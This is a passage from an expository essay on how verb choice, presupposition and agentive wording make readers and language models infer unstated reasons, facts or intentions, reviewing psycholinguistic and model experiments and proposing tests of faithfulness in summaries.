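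People seem to anticipate such reasons before they reach them. Rohde, Levy and Kehler (2011) used fragments such as "Melissa detests the children of the musician who". English readers normally expect the words after "who" to describe the nearer noun, the musician. They were more likely to expect a description of the children when the verb was "detests" than when it was "babysits", as if they expected to learn why Melissa detests them.

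### Early models: the right pronoun, the wrong reason

Researchers began testing models for implicit causality around 2020, mostly with GPT-2. The results conflicted. Upadhye, Bergen and Kehler found that one version's biases were weaker than people's or even reversed, while Davis and van Schijndel found that the largest version favoured the pronoun that fitted the verb.

Kementchedjhieva and her co-authors tested six English models on Ferstl's 305 verbs, with 200 versions of each sentence to average out the effect of particular names. They used the probabilities of "he" and "she" to compute the same bias score as for people. The scores of a medium-sized GPT-2 correlated only weakly with human scores (0.22, where 1 is a perfect match), partly because the model favored the object almost regardless of the verb. Correcting for this tendency raised the correlation to 0.38. ELECTRA, a model trained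 to spot replaced words in complete sentences, reached 0.72.

In a second experiment, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues added an explicit reason and left out only the pronoun, as in "John praised Mary because ___ had done well." The reason fitted the verb's bias in some sentences and went against it in others. The four models that could read text on both sides of the blank made more mistakes when the reason went against the bias, so the verb sometimes outweighed the stated reason. In a summary, this would be an intrinsic error, in which one reason replaces another. The two models that read only from left to right, as GPT models do, showed no consistent effect, so we can't assume that today's chatbots have the same fault.

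Getting the pronoun right is also much easier than giving a sensible reason. Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022), in *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, found that GPT-2's pronouns generally followed the verb's bias, although it did no better than chance with subject-biased verbs and female subjects. They then had it finish 1,000 sentences, and three people rated how reasonable each continuation was from 1 to 5. Only 32% had an average rating of 4 or more. In one of the poor ones, a woman surprised a man because of the black suit and tie he was wearing, which would make more sense if he had surprised her. With more frequent verbs, GPT-2 chose better pronouns but did not give more reasonable reasons.

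Zarrieß, Gröner and colleagues (2022), in *This isn't the bias you're looking for*, found that changing the names or genders of the two people in a sentence could affect German language models more than changing the type of verb. A human reader's idea of why Anna admired Karl should not depend much on his name.

### ChatGPT and Vicuna

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave twelve psycholinguistic experiments to ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open model, and ran each item 1,000 times. In the implicit causality experiment, the models completed 32 sentences, each in two versions, such as "Gary scared Anna because" and "Gary feared Anna because".

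In ChatGPT's completions, the pronoun referred to the object 95% of the time after verbs like "fear" and almost never after verbs like "scare". Vicuna's figures were 89% and 1%. Both models showed the same tendency as people, but more strongly. *HLB* (2024), a broader benchmark of how closely models' use of language resembles people's, includes the same test.

If this exaggerated bias carries over to summaries, it would make invented reasons less varied than human guesses. A few people out of a hundred might guess that Daniel criticised Maria because of something about Daniel, but a model with a bias like ChatGPT's would hardly ever write that. However, every fragment in this experiment ended in "because", so the experiment didn't measure how often the model would offer a reason unprompted.

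### Do models give a reason without being asked?

In their first study, Kankowski and colleagues had ten base models, which are trained only to predict the next word, continue German sentences like "Maria fascinated Peter," from the comma onwards. No model gave explanations in more than 37.5% of its usable continuations. After "fascinate" verbs, the models mostly continued with "when" or "as" and described something that happened at the same time. Between 40% and 77% of outputs, depending on the model, were unusable, often because they were relative clauses that explained nothing, such as one in which Lisa admired Steven, "who stayed close to her house".

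In the follow-up, *Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models*, Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues (2025) compared four newer base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning is further training on examples of requests and good responses, often guided by human ratings. It turns a base model into one that will summarise a document on request. The researchers report that instruction tuning made a large difference to all but the smallest model.

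| Who continued the sentence | Continuations that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| People | about 81% |
| Four base models, 1 to 12 billion parameters | 15–17% |
| The smallest model after instruction tuning | 12% |
| The three larger models after instruction tuning | 41–93% |

The 93% figure is from Mistral NeMo, the largest of the four models, which gave reasons more often than people did. The researchers suggest that instruction-tuning data contain more explicit reasoning than ordinary text, and that human raters may reward responses that match their own expectations about causes. They did not examine the training data, so this is conjecture. They also think tuning can strengthen a bias only if the model has already learned to tell the verbs apart, which would explain why the smallest model did not change.

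I think this is the most relevant of the model experiments, because instruction-tuned models are the ones people use for summaries. Its one serious weakness is that it tested only implicit causality verbs. A model that had learned to explain everything would also score 93%, and would give explanations just as readily after other verbs, such as "phoned". In most of the models, tuning increased explanations only after "admire" verbs, which is some evidence against this interpretation, because a general habit of explaining should have increased them after both types of verb. But people show no such difference between the two types, so the models' pattern doesn't quite match the human one.

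### Models and the rude children

Pan and Kehler included ordinary verbs for comparison. They wrote 240 sentences by crossing verbs like "detest" and "babysit" with descriptions like "arrogant and rude" and "live in La Jolla". They asked three OpenAI models questions such as "Does this sentence explain why Melissa detests the children?" and told them to give the explanation if there was one.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o found an explanation almost only where people would be expected to, in sentences that combined "detests" with "arrogant and rude". The older GPT-3.5 also found the most explanations in those sentences, but it found many in the others, mostly by treating the description of the children as a reason when it wasn't meant as one. For example, it might give living in La Jolla as the reason Melissa detests some children.

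For GPT-2 and four small Llama models from Meta, the researchers could examine the probabilities directly. They added ", and I don't know why." to each sentence and measured the probability each model assigned to that ending. If a model has already treated "arrogant and rude" as the reason, the ending should be less probable. This was true of the Llama models, but GPT-2 showed no such effect.

The same measurement gives some of the best evidence that models associate these verbs with an open question. When the description gave no reason, all four Llama models assigned "and I don't know why" a higher probability after "detests" than after "babysits", by a factor of roughly three to four if the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual. This suggests that the verb makes the question of why more likely to come up, whether or not an answer follows. A summary could say that the source gives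 no reason and still sound natural.

In the second experiment, the models had to choose between "is" and "are" after "Melissa detests the children of the musician who". A model that chooses "are" expects a description of the children. In all four Llama models, verbs like "detest" shifted the probabilities towards the noun they applied to, here "children", before any description had appeared. Of the OpenAI models, which included GPT-4o, only GPT-4 showed the shift. The OpenAI models picked from a list instead of having their probabilities measured, so the negative results may partly reflect the task. Pan and Kehler had no human answers to the same questions, so it is impossible to say whether GPT-4 draws these inferences more or less often than people do.

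### "Washed" and "was washing"

The form of a verb can also suggest a cause. "Rob washed the dishes" presents the washing as finished, while "Rob was washing the dishes" presents it as ongoing. Linguists call this difference aspect. If the story then mentions a sudden loud noise, readers of the second version are more likely to think the dishes caused it, because Rob may still have been holding one.

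In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on 16 stories of this kind. In the story about Rob, Alisha is meanwhile watering plants and arranging flowers in a special vase, which is another possible cause of the loud noise. The models answered the question "Why was there a loud noise?" under 30 different wordings of the prompt.

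Like people, the models named the earlier event as the cause more often when it was unfinished. Most models named it considerably less often than people did, although the larger models came closer. When the event was finished, about a third of people still named it as the cause, and every model named it much less often.

The result shows that models and people weigh the candidate causes differently, but not that models are more willing to leave a cause open. The question asked for a cause, so a model that didn't name the dishes could have named the vase instead.

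In another part of the study, after a story in which Lena "was running" downstairs, people accepted the statement "Lena not downstairs" as true in 71% of cases. The models accepted such statements in 18%. When the story said that she "ran" downstairs, models and people were about equally accurate on whether she had arrived. The models therefore tended to treat unfinished actions as finished. If a source said that Maria was leaving the room when the chair called the vote, a model with this tendency might write in a summary that she had left before the vote, and a reader could infer her motive from a departure that was never completed.

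### Would the same verbs change a summary?

All of these experiments had models finish a fragment or answer a question, and neither task is much like summarising. A model completing "Gary scared Anna because" has to give a reason, and there is no source for that reason to contradict or go beyond, so the completions are not hallucinations in any useful sense. A model summarising a source can always end the sentence at "Daniel criticised her" without giving a reason. The newest models in these studies came out in 2024, so they are also old by now.

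Still, behaviour on one task could plausibly carry over to the other. Once a model has written "Daniel criticised her", it may well continue with "for" and a reason. The model can also introduce the verb when the source doesn't use it. If the source says that Daniel told Maria her figures were wrong and that he expected better, "criticised" is a fair summary, but it makes readers expect a single fault where the source described a conversation.

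None of these studies measured whether implicit causality verbs raise the rate of invented reasons in summaries, and the question appears to be untested. The experiment would not be hard to run. It needs short sources that are identical except for one sentence, such as these endings to the account of Maria's meeting:

| Last sentence of the source | Where people would look for a reason |
|---|---|
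| "Daniel phoned her the next day." | nowhere in particular |
| "Daniel criticised her the next day." | something about Maria |
| "Daniel apologised to her the next day." | something about Daniel |
| "Daniel criticised her the next day for the figures in her report." | the source already gives one |

If the verb matters, models should invent a reason for Daniel's behaviour more often in the second and third versions than in the first. The reason should be about Maria when he criticises her and about Daniel when he apologises. The last version keeps the verb but states a reason, which answers the objection that criticism and phone calls are different sorts of events. It would also show how often a model replaces the stated reason with the vote.

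The better way to choose comparison verbs is to have people continue each sentence after a full stop, as Kehler and colleagues did, and pick verbs that rarely lead to explanations. A bias score near zero is not a sound basis for choosing them, because a verb can favor neither participant and still leave people wanting an explanation.

The test should also control for event order. In experiments on causal reasoning about stories, Lipton, Wilder and their co-authors found that models often inferred causes from the order of events. Maria's departure comes just before Daniel's criticism, so a model might connect the two regardless of the verb. Some versions should therefore mention the departure last, and others should leave it out. Varying the names and genders would guard against the problem that Zarrieß and colleagues found.

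Annotators would then mark every reason for Daniel's action that the source doesn't entail. They should separately count sentences like "Daniel criticised Maria, who had left before the vote", which suggest a reason without stating it. They should also record when a model states that the source gives no reason. People should summarise the same sources, to show whether the models' behaviour is unusual.

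The number of summaries depends on how rare invented reasons are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

summaries. If the verb raised the rate from 5% to 10%, about 430 per version would be enough. GPT-5 wrote few unfaithful sentences of any kind in the VeriGray data, though, so a rise from 1% to 2% may be more realistic for a current model, and that would take about 2,300. Those summaries could not all come from the story about Maria, because repeated summaries of one text resemble each other and would mostly show how models handle that text. The experiment would need dozens of verbs, each in several stories.

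## How does presupposition bring in facts nobody stated?

An editor who doubts the summary of Maria's meeting might change it to "Daniel did not criticise Maria for dodging the vote." The sentence now denies the criticism, but most readers will still believe Maria dodged the vote. They will also believe it if the editor turns the sentence into a question ("Did Daniel criticise Maria for dodging the vote?") or adds "perhaps".

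The dodging survives because it is a presupposition, something the sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. Linguists call the words and constructions that create presuppositions triggers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a small sample of ten kinds. Almost any summary contains some triggers, and most are harmless. "Maria left the meeting" presupposes that there was a meeting, which the source supports. A presupposition becomes a problem when the source doesn't support it.

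### The negation test

The usual way to find a presupposition is to negate the sentence and see what remains.

| Trigger | Sentence | Negation | What both take for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" (a definite description) | "The argument with Daniel upset Maria." | "The argument with Daniel did not upset Maria." | they had an argument |
| "stop" | "Maria has stopped avoiding votes." | "Maria has not stopped avoiding votes." | she used to avoid them |
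| "again" | "Maria left early again." | "Maria did not leave early again." | she had left early before |
| "realise" | "Daniel realised that Maria was hiding something." | "Daniel did not realise that Maria was hiding something." | she was hiding something |
| "regret" | "Maria regretted avoiding the vote." | "Maria did not regret avoiding the vote." | she avoided it |
| "why" | "Daniel asked why Maria avoided the vote." | "Daniel did not ask why Maria avoided the vote." | she avoided it |

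Linguists say that presuppositions project, meaning that they survive when the sentence containing them becomes part of a negation, a question, an "if" clause or a "maybe". An ordinary assertion doesn't survive negation, since "Maria did not leave early" gives no reason to think that she did. Attributing a claim to someone with a verb like "think" weakens its presuppositions but doesn't reliably remove them. Somebody who believes that Maria avoided nothing could still say, "Daniel thinks Maria regrets avoiding the vote."

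In the notation used earlier, a sentence $s$ presupposes $p$ if

$$s \vDash p \quad\text{and}\quad \neg s \vDash p$$

If every sentence had to be true or false, only a $p$ that is always true could satisfy both conditions. The philosopher P. F. Strawson avoided this by allowing some sentences to be neither. On this view, if Maria never avoided the vote, "Maria regretted avoiding the vote" is neither true nor false.

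Under this definition, anything that entails $s$ also entails $p$, so a source that does not entail $p$ cannot entail $s$. Formal schemes like VeriGray's therefore already count an unsupported presupposition against a summary. But an annotator looking for evidence of regret can easily forget to check whether Maria had anything to regret.

Presuppositions are also harder to take back than the suggestions Grice described, such as the one that the petrol station is open. Nobody can sensibly add "but she never avoided it" to "Maria regretted avoiding the vote". The denial makes sense only when the first part is negative, as in "Maria did not regret avoiding the vote, because she never avoided it."

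### How listeners come to accept a presupposition

Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher of language, described conversation in terms of common ground, which is everything the participants mutually take for granted. An assertion adds something to the common ground, while a presupposition is supposed to be there already. But people constantly presuppose things that their listeners don't know. In Stalnaker's example, Phoebe tells her colleagues that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her cat at the vet. They had no idea that she had a cat. Von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, spells out what happens next:

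1. The words "my cat" require the common ground to include the fact that Phoebe has a cat.
2. Her colleagues assume that she wants her excuse to succeed, so she must expect that fact to be in place when they take the excuse in.
3. The only thing missing is their own belief that she has a cat.
4. If they are willing, they adopt that belief and then add the excuse itself to the common ground.

The common ground has to include Phoebe's cat when her colleagues process the excuse, which happens slightly after she speaks. She can therefore presuppose the cat without pretending that they already knew about it.

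David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, named this process accommodation and gave a rule for it. If someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, that presupposition comes into existence at that moment, other things being equal and "within certain limits". Lewis contrasted this with baseball, where a batter needs four balls to walk to first base, and walking there after three doesn't change the count. In conversation, what is presupposed does tend to change to make the remark acceptable, provided that nobody objects.

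Lewis did not specify the limits of accommodation. According to von Fintel, it depends on the listeners' willingness. They tend to go along when they have no opinion on the matter and trust the speaker to know, or when they don't care enough to interrupt. Accommodation is unlikely if they already believe the opposite.

Listeners are also more likely to accept a presupposition if it is plausible. In an example from *Pragmatic Accommodation* (Kissine and Pantazi, 2021), listeners accept that a colleague who blames her car for being late owns a car, but they probably wouldn't accept that a colleague who blames her camel owns a camel. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) cites work by Judith Degen and Judith Tonhauser on prior beliefs and notes that listeners are less likely to accept "my penguin" than "my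 dog" in a sentence about a trip to the vet.

Listeners can nevertheless learn important news through accommodation. Kissine and Pantazi discuss von Fintel's example of a daughter who tells her father she forgot to mention that "my fiancé and I are moving to Seattle next week". The father may learn of her engagement only from the phrase "my fiancé". He could reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know you had a fiancé." The same protest about Seattle would sound odd, because she was openly telling him about the move.

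People reading a summary are vulnerable to being misled in this way. They usually haven't read the source, they assume that the model has, and they want the gist without a debate, so both of von Fintel's conditions apply. They also have no speaker to interrupt with a question. The plausibility limit offers little protection because it only leads readers to reject claims that are hard to believe, and an invented motive can be believable.

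People reading a summary also expect it to leave things out. Von Fintel compares the opening of a novel to a conversation that the reader joins halfway through and has to reconstruct. If a summary mentions "the argument with Daniel", a reader may reasonably assume that the source describes the argument and that the model left out the details.

### "Did you see the broken headlight?"

Psychologists have tested how much a presupposition can change what people report. In a study by Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni, described in Loftus (1975), 100 students watched a short film of a car accident and then answered 22 questions. Six were key questions, three about things in the film and three about things that were not in it. Half the students read questions of the form "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half "Did you see the broken headlight?"

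According to Kissine and Pantazi, students reported seeing the absent objects 15% of the time after "the" and 7% of the time after "a". With 50 students in each group and three such questions, that is roughly 22 false reports after "the" and 10 or 11 after "a". Most students in both groups avoided the error. A student might also have taken "the" as a hint that the experimenter knew there was a broken headlight, and answered yes without remembering one.

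A later experiment by Loftus, Miller and Burns makes that explanation less convincing. People saw slides of a red car at either a stop sign or a yield sign, and then answered a question that presupposed one of the two. When they had to pick the slide they had seen from a pair, 75% chose correctly if the question had matched the slide, but only 41% if it hadn't. Guessing would have given 50%, so the false presupposition led people toward the wrong slide. In a follow-up, the researchers told people that the question might have mentioned the wrong sign and asked what they had seen and what they had read. Only 12% of the misled group answered correctly.

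Kissine and Pantazi take these results as evidence that accommodation is close to automatic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that listeners choose to cooperate. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the experiments mostly presupposed things people expect at the scene of an accident, such as broken headlights and stop signs. They didn't measure how many witnesses would have remembered something unexpected.

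The witnesses had at least seen the event, but someone who only reads about Maria's meeting has no memory of it to check the summary's wording against.

### When the model reads a presupposition

A model can pick up a presupposition from the user's request. Suppose a user pastes the three sentences about Maria and asks, "Why did she avoid the vote?" The question presupposes that she avoided it, but nothing in the sentences shows that she did, or why. If the model replies that she probably expected to lose, its answer repeats the unsupported claim and adds an invented reason.

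A more cautious model might reply, "I can't tell from the notes why she avoided the vote." This reply invents no reason, but it still presupposes that Maria avoided the vote, because "why" triggers that presupposition and the negation doesn't remove it. The user will probably go on believing that she did, and the model, which has read the notes, will seem to agree. A better reply would be, "The notes record only that she left ten minutes before the vote, not that she avoided it."

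Presuppositions can also come from people quoted in the source. Suppose the source is a chat log in which Daniel asks Maria why she avoided the vote, and she answers that she had a train to catch. She doesn't object to the word "avoided", perhaps because she doesn't want a quarrel. By Lewis's rule, they can now carry on as if she had avoided it. A model that merges the question with the answer might write, "Maria said that she avoided the vote because she had a train to catch." This presents Daniel's assumption as something Maria admitted. The model could avoid the error by writing, "Daniel suggested that Maria had avoided the vote, and she said that she had a train to catch."

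### When the model writes one

A model can also create a presupposition when neither the user nor the source contains one. Brevity probably encourages this, because clauses are often shortened into noun phrases. "Maria left to avoid the vote, and this angered Daniel" becomes "Maria's avoidance of the vote angered Daniel." The longer version asserts Maria's motive, so a reader may question it, while the shorter version takes the motive for granted and asserts only that Daniel was angry.

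The same word can assert a claim in one position and presuppose it in another. "Maria dodged the vote" asserts that she dodged it, and "Maria did not dodge the vote" takes that back. In "Daniel criticised her for dodging it", the dodging moves into the background, where the negation cannot reach it. (Verbs like "dodge" also assign blame, which is a separate problem.)

Verbs of speaking can also imply facts that the source doesn't contain. If a source reads, "Maria told Daniel that she left at 3:10," a model might write that she "finally admitted" it. "Admitted" suggests that leaving at that time was something to hide, and "finally" suggests that Daniel had to press her to say so.

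A negative sentence such as "Maria has not admitted that she left to avoid the vote" can be even more misleading. Someone who checks the source will find no admission and may well approve the sentence. But most readers will conclude that Maria did leave to avoid the vote and refuses to admit it.

### Politicians at the wrong conference

Research on models has focused on presuppositions in users' questions. Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 German prompts that placed a politician at another party's conference. In one, they asked whether the AfD, a far-right party, resented that its co-leader Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU, which he had not done. The prompts combined 23 triggers with negations, modal words and plain questions. Three models each answered every prompt three times.

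Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, replied that the AfD had indeed taken the language course badly, and that some members had criticised it as cooperation with a party they rejected. The false event and the resentment were already in the prompt, but the model added the reason for the resentment.

A companion study, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025), tested the same models on parties' official positions. It used 882 loaded questions, in which verbs such as "discover" presupposed the opposite of a party's position. For example, it asked whether voters had discovered that the CDU and its sister party wanted to replace the euro with a national currency. Human annotators classified the answers in both studies.

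| Model | Conference prompts: accepted | Conference prompts: rejected | Party positions: accepted | Party positions: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 84% | 41% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 16% | 31% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 2% | 64% | 10% |

The remaining answers were too vague or irrelevant to count as either. Llama gave many such answers, so its low acceptance rate on party positions is less impressive than it seems.

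In the conference prompts, the models accepted false presuppositions clearly more often when they were plausible. GPT-4o accepted 18% of those about likely activities, such as giving a speech, but only 2% of those about unlikely ones, such as karaoke. Llama accepted 58% and 43%, respectively. GPT-4o also accepted more false presuppositions when the two parties were politically close. The type of trigger had no consistent effect.

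This resembles the human pattern with the dog and the penguin, and it is a bad sign for invented reasons, because they are usually plausible. We can't say whether the models did worse than people, because Sieker and colleagues did not test any people. They chose falsehoods that they expected people to reject outright, but Loftus's witnesses suggest that some people would have accepted them.

### Knowing the answer is not enough

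A model might accept a false presupposition simply because it doesn't know the facts. To check for this, Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked about each position directly. They used two yes-or-no questions, one containing the true position, where the correct answer was yes, and one containing its opposite, where the correct answer was no. They asked each question three times, so a model could give up to six correct answers per position.

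GPT-4o did much better on loaded questions when it had answered the corresponding direct questions correctly. But even when it got all six right, it rejected the falsehood all three times in only 53% of cases. Mistral most often accepted the falsehood all three times, even when its direct answers were all correct.

The researchers suggest that models imitate a human habit called face-saving, in which people avoid contradicting someone so as not to embarrass them. They point out that GPT-4o answered 90% of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes and 64% when it was no. For Mistral, the figures were 80% and 43%. A general bias towards answering yes would produce the same gap, so the evidence for face-saving in particular is weak. Either tendency could lead a model to accept that Maria avoided the vote if a user asked whether she regretted avoiding it.

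### Do reasoning models do better?

Both German studies used models from 2024. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them notice a false assumption. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They compared six models with reasoning on and with it off or reduced.

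The researchers put each claim to the models in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile. In the neutral version, they asked the model to verify it. In a stronger version, they described it as widely accepted and asked for more evidence. In the strongest, they told the model to write a report confirming it.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11%. The reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims when averaged over the five versions, and 37% to 70% in the strongest version. Some of those failures were not due to presupposition, since the models also got neutral questions wrong, so the drop between versions is more informative. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 84% of false claims after a neutral question, 76% when the user called the claim widely accepted, and 59% when the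 user demanded a report. For GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, the figures were 79%, 63% and 30%.

Reasoning helped most in the strongest version, where Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged only 45% of the false claims without it. But the reasoning models also gave fewer neutral answers, so they were more likely to take a side when they were wrong. The researchers read 240 responses, from two of the models, that supported false claims. The written reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them, and in most of those cases small errors in gathering evidence then added up to a confident wrong conclusion.

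"Presupposition" has a looser meaning in this study than in linguistics. Calling a claim widely accepted asserts something about it, and a model that writes the requested report may be following an instruction rather than accepting a belief. The middle version is closest to a user who innocently takes something for granted, and the drop for that version was 8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for GPT-OSS.

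### From answering questions to writing summaries

None of these experiments involved summaries, where models could do better or worse. A model answering a question about the CDU has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date. Checking should be easier when a model summarises Maria's meeting, because the whole source is in its input.

However, the presuppositions in these studies were false, so a model that had learned the relevant facts could contradict them. Nothing in the source contradicts the claim that Maria avoided the vote. To reject it, the model has to detect that support is missing, which may well be harder than detecting a conflict. The German prompts also called for a yes or no, while a loaded "why" question calls for a reason and so seems more likely to produce an invented one.

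Four questions about the same three sentences would separate these possibilities:

| Question | What it presupposes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did Maria leave the meeting?" | she left | supports it |
| "Why did Maria avoid the vote?" | she avoided the vote | leaves it open |
| "Why did Maria bring her parrot to the meeting?" | she brought a parrot | leaves it open, but it is implausible |
| "Why did Maria leave at 3:30?" | she left at 3:30 | contradicts it |

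If models correct the time and question the mention of the parrot but explain the avoidance, then tests that use only false presuppositions underestimate the problem. Even the first question could produce an invented reason, since the source doesn't explain why she left, but the presupposition would not be the cause in that case.

Measuring the presuppositions that models introduce on their own takes a different test, because the request has to be neutral. Annotators could collect ordinary summaries, mark each presupposition trigger, and check whether the source supports what is presupposed. They would need to check negative sentences too, because "Maria never admitted that" still presupposes that there was something to admit.

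## How does an event become somebody's deliberate act?

A summary can also add an intention just through its choice of verb. Suppose the notes on Maria's meeting have two more lines: "A vase broke. Daniel asked Maria about it, and she did not answer." A model might shorten this to "Maria smashed a vase and refused to answer Daniel." The notes connect Maria with the vase only through Daniel's question, and she may not have heard him. The summary gives no motive, but its verbs present both the breakage and the silence as deliberate.

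### From breaking to smashing

Like the broken glass earlier, a vase or a silence can be described in several ways, and each commits the writer to something different.

| Wording | What it adds | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| "The vase broke." | no doer at all | a draught knocked it over |
| "The vase was broken." (as an event) | a doer or cause, left unnamed | the cat did it |
| "Maria broke the vase." | a named doer | her sleeve caught it |
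| "Maria smashed the vase." | force, and a hint of purpose | she tripped and fell against it |
| "Maria did not answer." | no decision | she did not hear the question |
| "Maria failed to answer." | an expectation that she would answer | she did not hear the question |
| "Maria refused to answer." | awareness of the question, and a decision | she had promised somebody to keep quiet |

Adding "by accident" shows which of these verbs require a purpose. "Maria smashed the vase by accident" makes sense, so "smashed" only suggests that she meant to do it. "Maria refused to answer by accident" makes no sense, because refusing is a decision. "Refused" therefore adds a stronger claim about intent than "smashed", although it looks less dramatic.

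*Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action* (Eisenkoeck, 2019) describes a 1997 study in which the psychologists Malle and Knobe identified what people require before they call an act intentional. The person must want an outcome, believe the act will bring it about, decide to act, have the skill to do it and be aware of doing it. Maria's silence is not evidence of any of these.

### Do people assume that acts are deliberate?

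In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) proposed that people see every action as intentional by default and need extra mental effort to see it as an accident. In the first of three experiments, people read sentences such as "She broke the vase" and decided whether such an act is generally done on purpose or by accident. For acts that are usually accidents, people given 2.4 seconds per sentence answered "on purpose" 22% of the time, compared with 15% for those given five seconds. Even the hurried group chose "by accident" nearly four times out of five, so if there is a default, it is easy to override.

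In the second experiment, which was closer to summarising, people described the events in their own words without being reminded that these could be accidents. They mostly described deliberate acts, even for the vase. In the third, one group sorted sentences into intentional and unintentional acts, while another judged the same sentences for pleasantness. The first group later remembered more of the unintentional acts than the second did. Rosset took this as a sign that recognising an accident requires more thought.

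Attempts to repeat the first experiment have had mixed results. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found that time pressure did not make people more likely to see ambiguous acts as intentional. Their participants also responded faster to unintentional acts than to intentional ones, which is the reverse of what Rosset's theory predicts. Eisenkoeck points out that their sample was smaller, and that an effect did appear when they pooled all the ambiguous sentences. Eisenkoeck then ran a larger replication with 294 people and did find a difference:

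| Sentence type | "On purpose", 5 seconds | "On purpose", 2.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Usually an accident ("She broke the vase") | 27% | 32% |
| Usually deliberate ("He ripped the piece of paper") | 73% | 68% |
| Clearly an accident ("He sneezed from allergies") | 5% | 12% |
| Clearly deliberate ("She baked a cake") | 96% | 91% |

The first row supports Rosset, but under time pressure all four figures moved towards 50%, as they would if hurried people guessed more often. When Eisenkoeck excluded everyone who had misjudged more than one of the clear cases of either kind, the difference in the first row remained (23% and 28%) and the difference in the second row disappeared. Guessing is therefore probably not the whole explanation. However, the exclusion removed 53 of the 129 hurried participants, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

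*Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias* (Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore, 2024) tested for the bias with videos instead of sentences. People watched a finger move down on a key and judged whether the person had pressed it or a hidden mechanism had pulled the finger. The mechanism had pulled it every time, but in both experiments people called the movement intentional in roughly 60% of trials. Remembering a string of digits at the same time made no significant difference, although on Rosset's theory it should have made accidents harder to recognise. People seem to lean towards seeing intention, but Rosset's explanation is doubtful.

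Rosset also acknowledged that the wording of the sentences could affect the results, because writers often say when something was an accident. If a source says "Maria accidentally broke the vase" and a model's summary leaves out "accidentally", the sentence is still true, but readers who expect a writer to mention an accident may conclude that she broke it on purpose.

An act can also be deliberate under one description and not under another. Maria presumably meant to walk through the door, but it doesn't follow that she meant to miss the vote. In five studies reported in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, Monroe, Reeder and James (2015) found that people judge concrete, low-level behaviours to be intentional regardless of what they know about the person's state of mind. The researchers argue that more abstract descriptions call for a separate judgment. A summary that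 changes the concrete "left the room" to the abstract "avoided the vote" therefore needs evidence about Maria's state of mind.

### Choosing the subject of the sentence

Grammar can make one person seem to act more deliberately than another, even when both do the same thing. "Frank exchanged products with Steven" describes the same event as "Steven exchanged products with Frank". In *Syntactic Biases in Intentionality Judgments*, Strickland, Fischer and colleagues (2011) showed sentences of this kind to 1,000 people online and asked them to rate how intentionally one of the two had acted, on a seven-point scale. The subject of the sentence averaged 5.63 and the other person 5.01. When both names were the subject, as in "Frank and Steven exchanged books", the ratings were almost equal.

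In a second experiment, 45 people rated the subject of such sentences as more intentional by 1.22 points, then agreed that the sentences mean the same in either order. After they had thought about the logic, the gap shrank to 0.38. Someone skimming a summary is unlikely to think it through. If a source records that Maria and Daniel argued, "Maria argued with Daniel" is a faithful summary, but it may make her seem to have started the argument.

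### Wording and blame

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, measured how such choices of wording affect blame. In their first study, 236 students read about a Mrs Smith, whose napkin catches fire in a restaurant. They read either that she "toppled the candle" or that "the candle toppled", with similar changes throughout. Students who read the first version blamed her more (4.83 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale) and wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689).

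In the second study, 179 students learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs Smith. The wording still changed the payment, from $578 to $731, so wording seems to affect penalties even when readers already have a verdict on blame.

These students had only the text to go on. "She toppled the candle" means that Mrs Smith made it fall, while "the candle toppled" leaves that open, so some extra blame is reasonable. The third study partly addresses this objection. It used the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast, which nearly all of the 589 participants had heard of. Those who read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame on average, while those who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30%. The effect was about the same for people who also watched the video.

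The main result has held up in English. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant studies with American participants and confirmed the results of both. With Croatian students, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, also found effects on blame and payment among American undergraduates.

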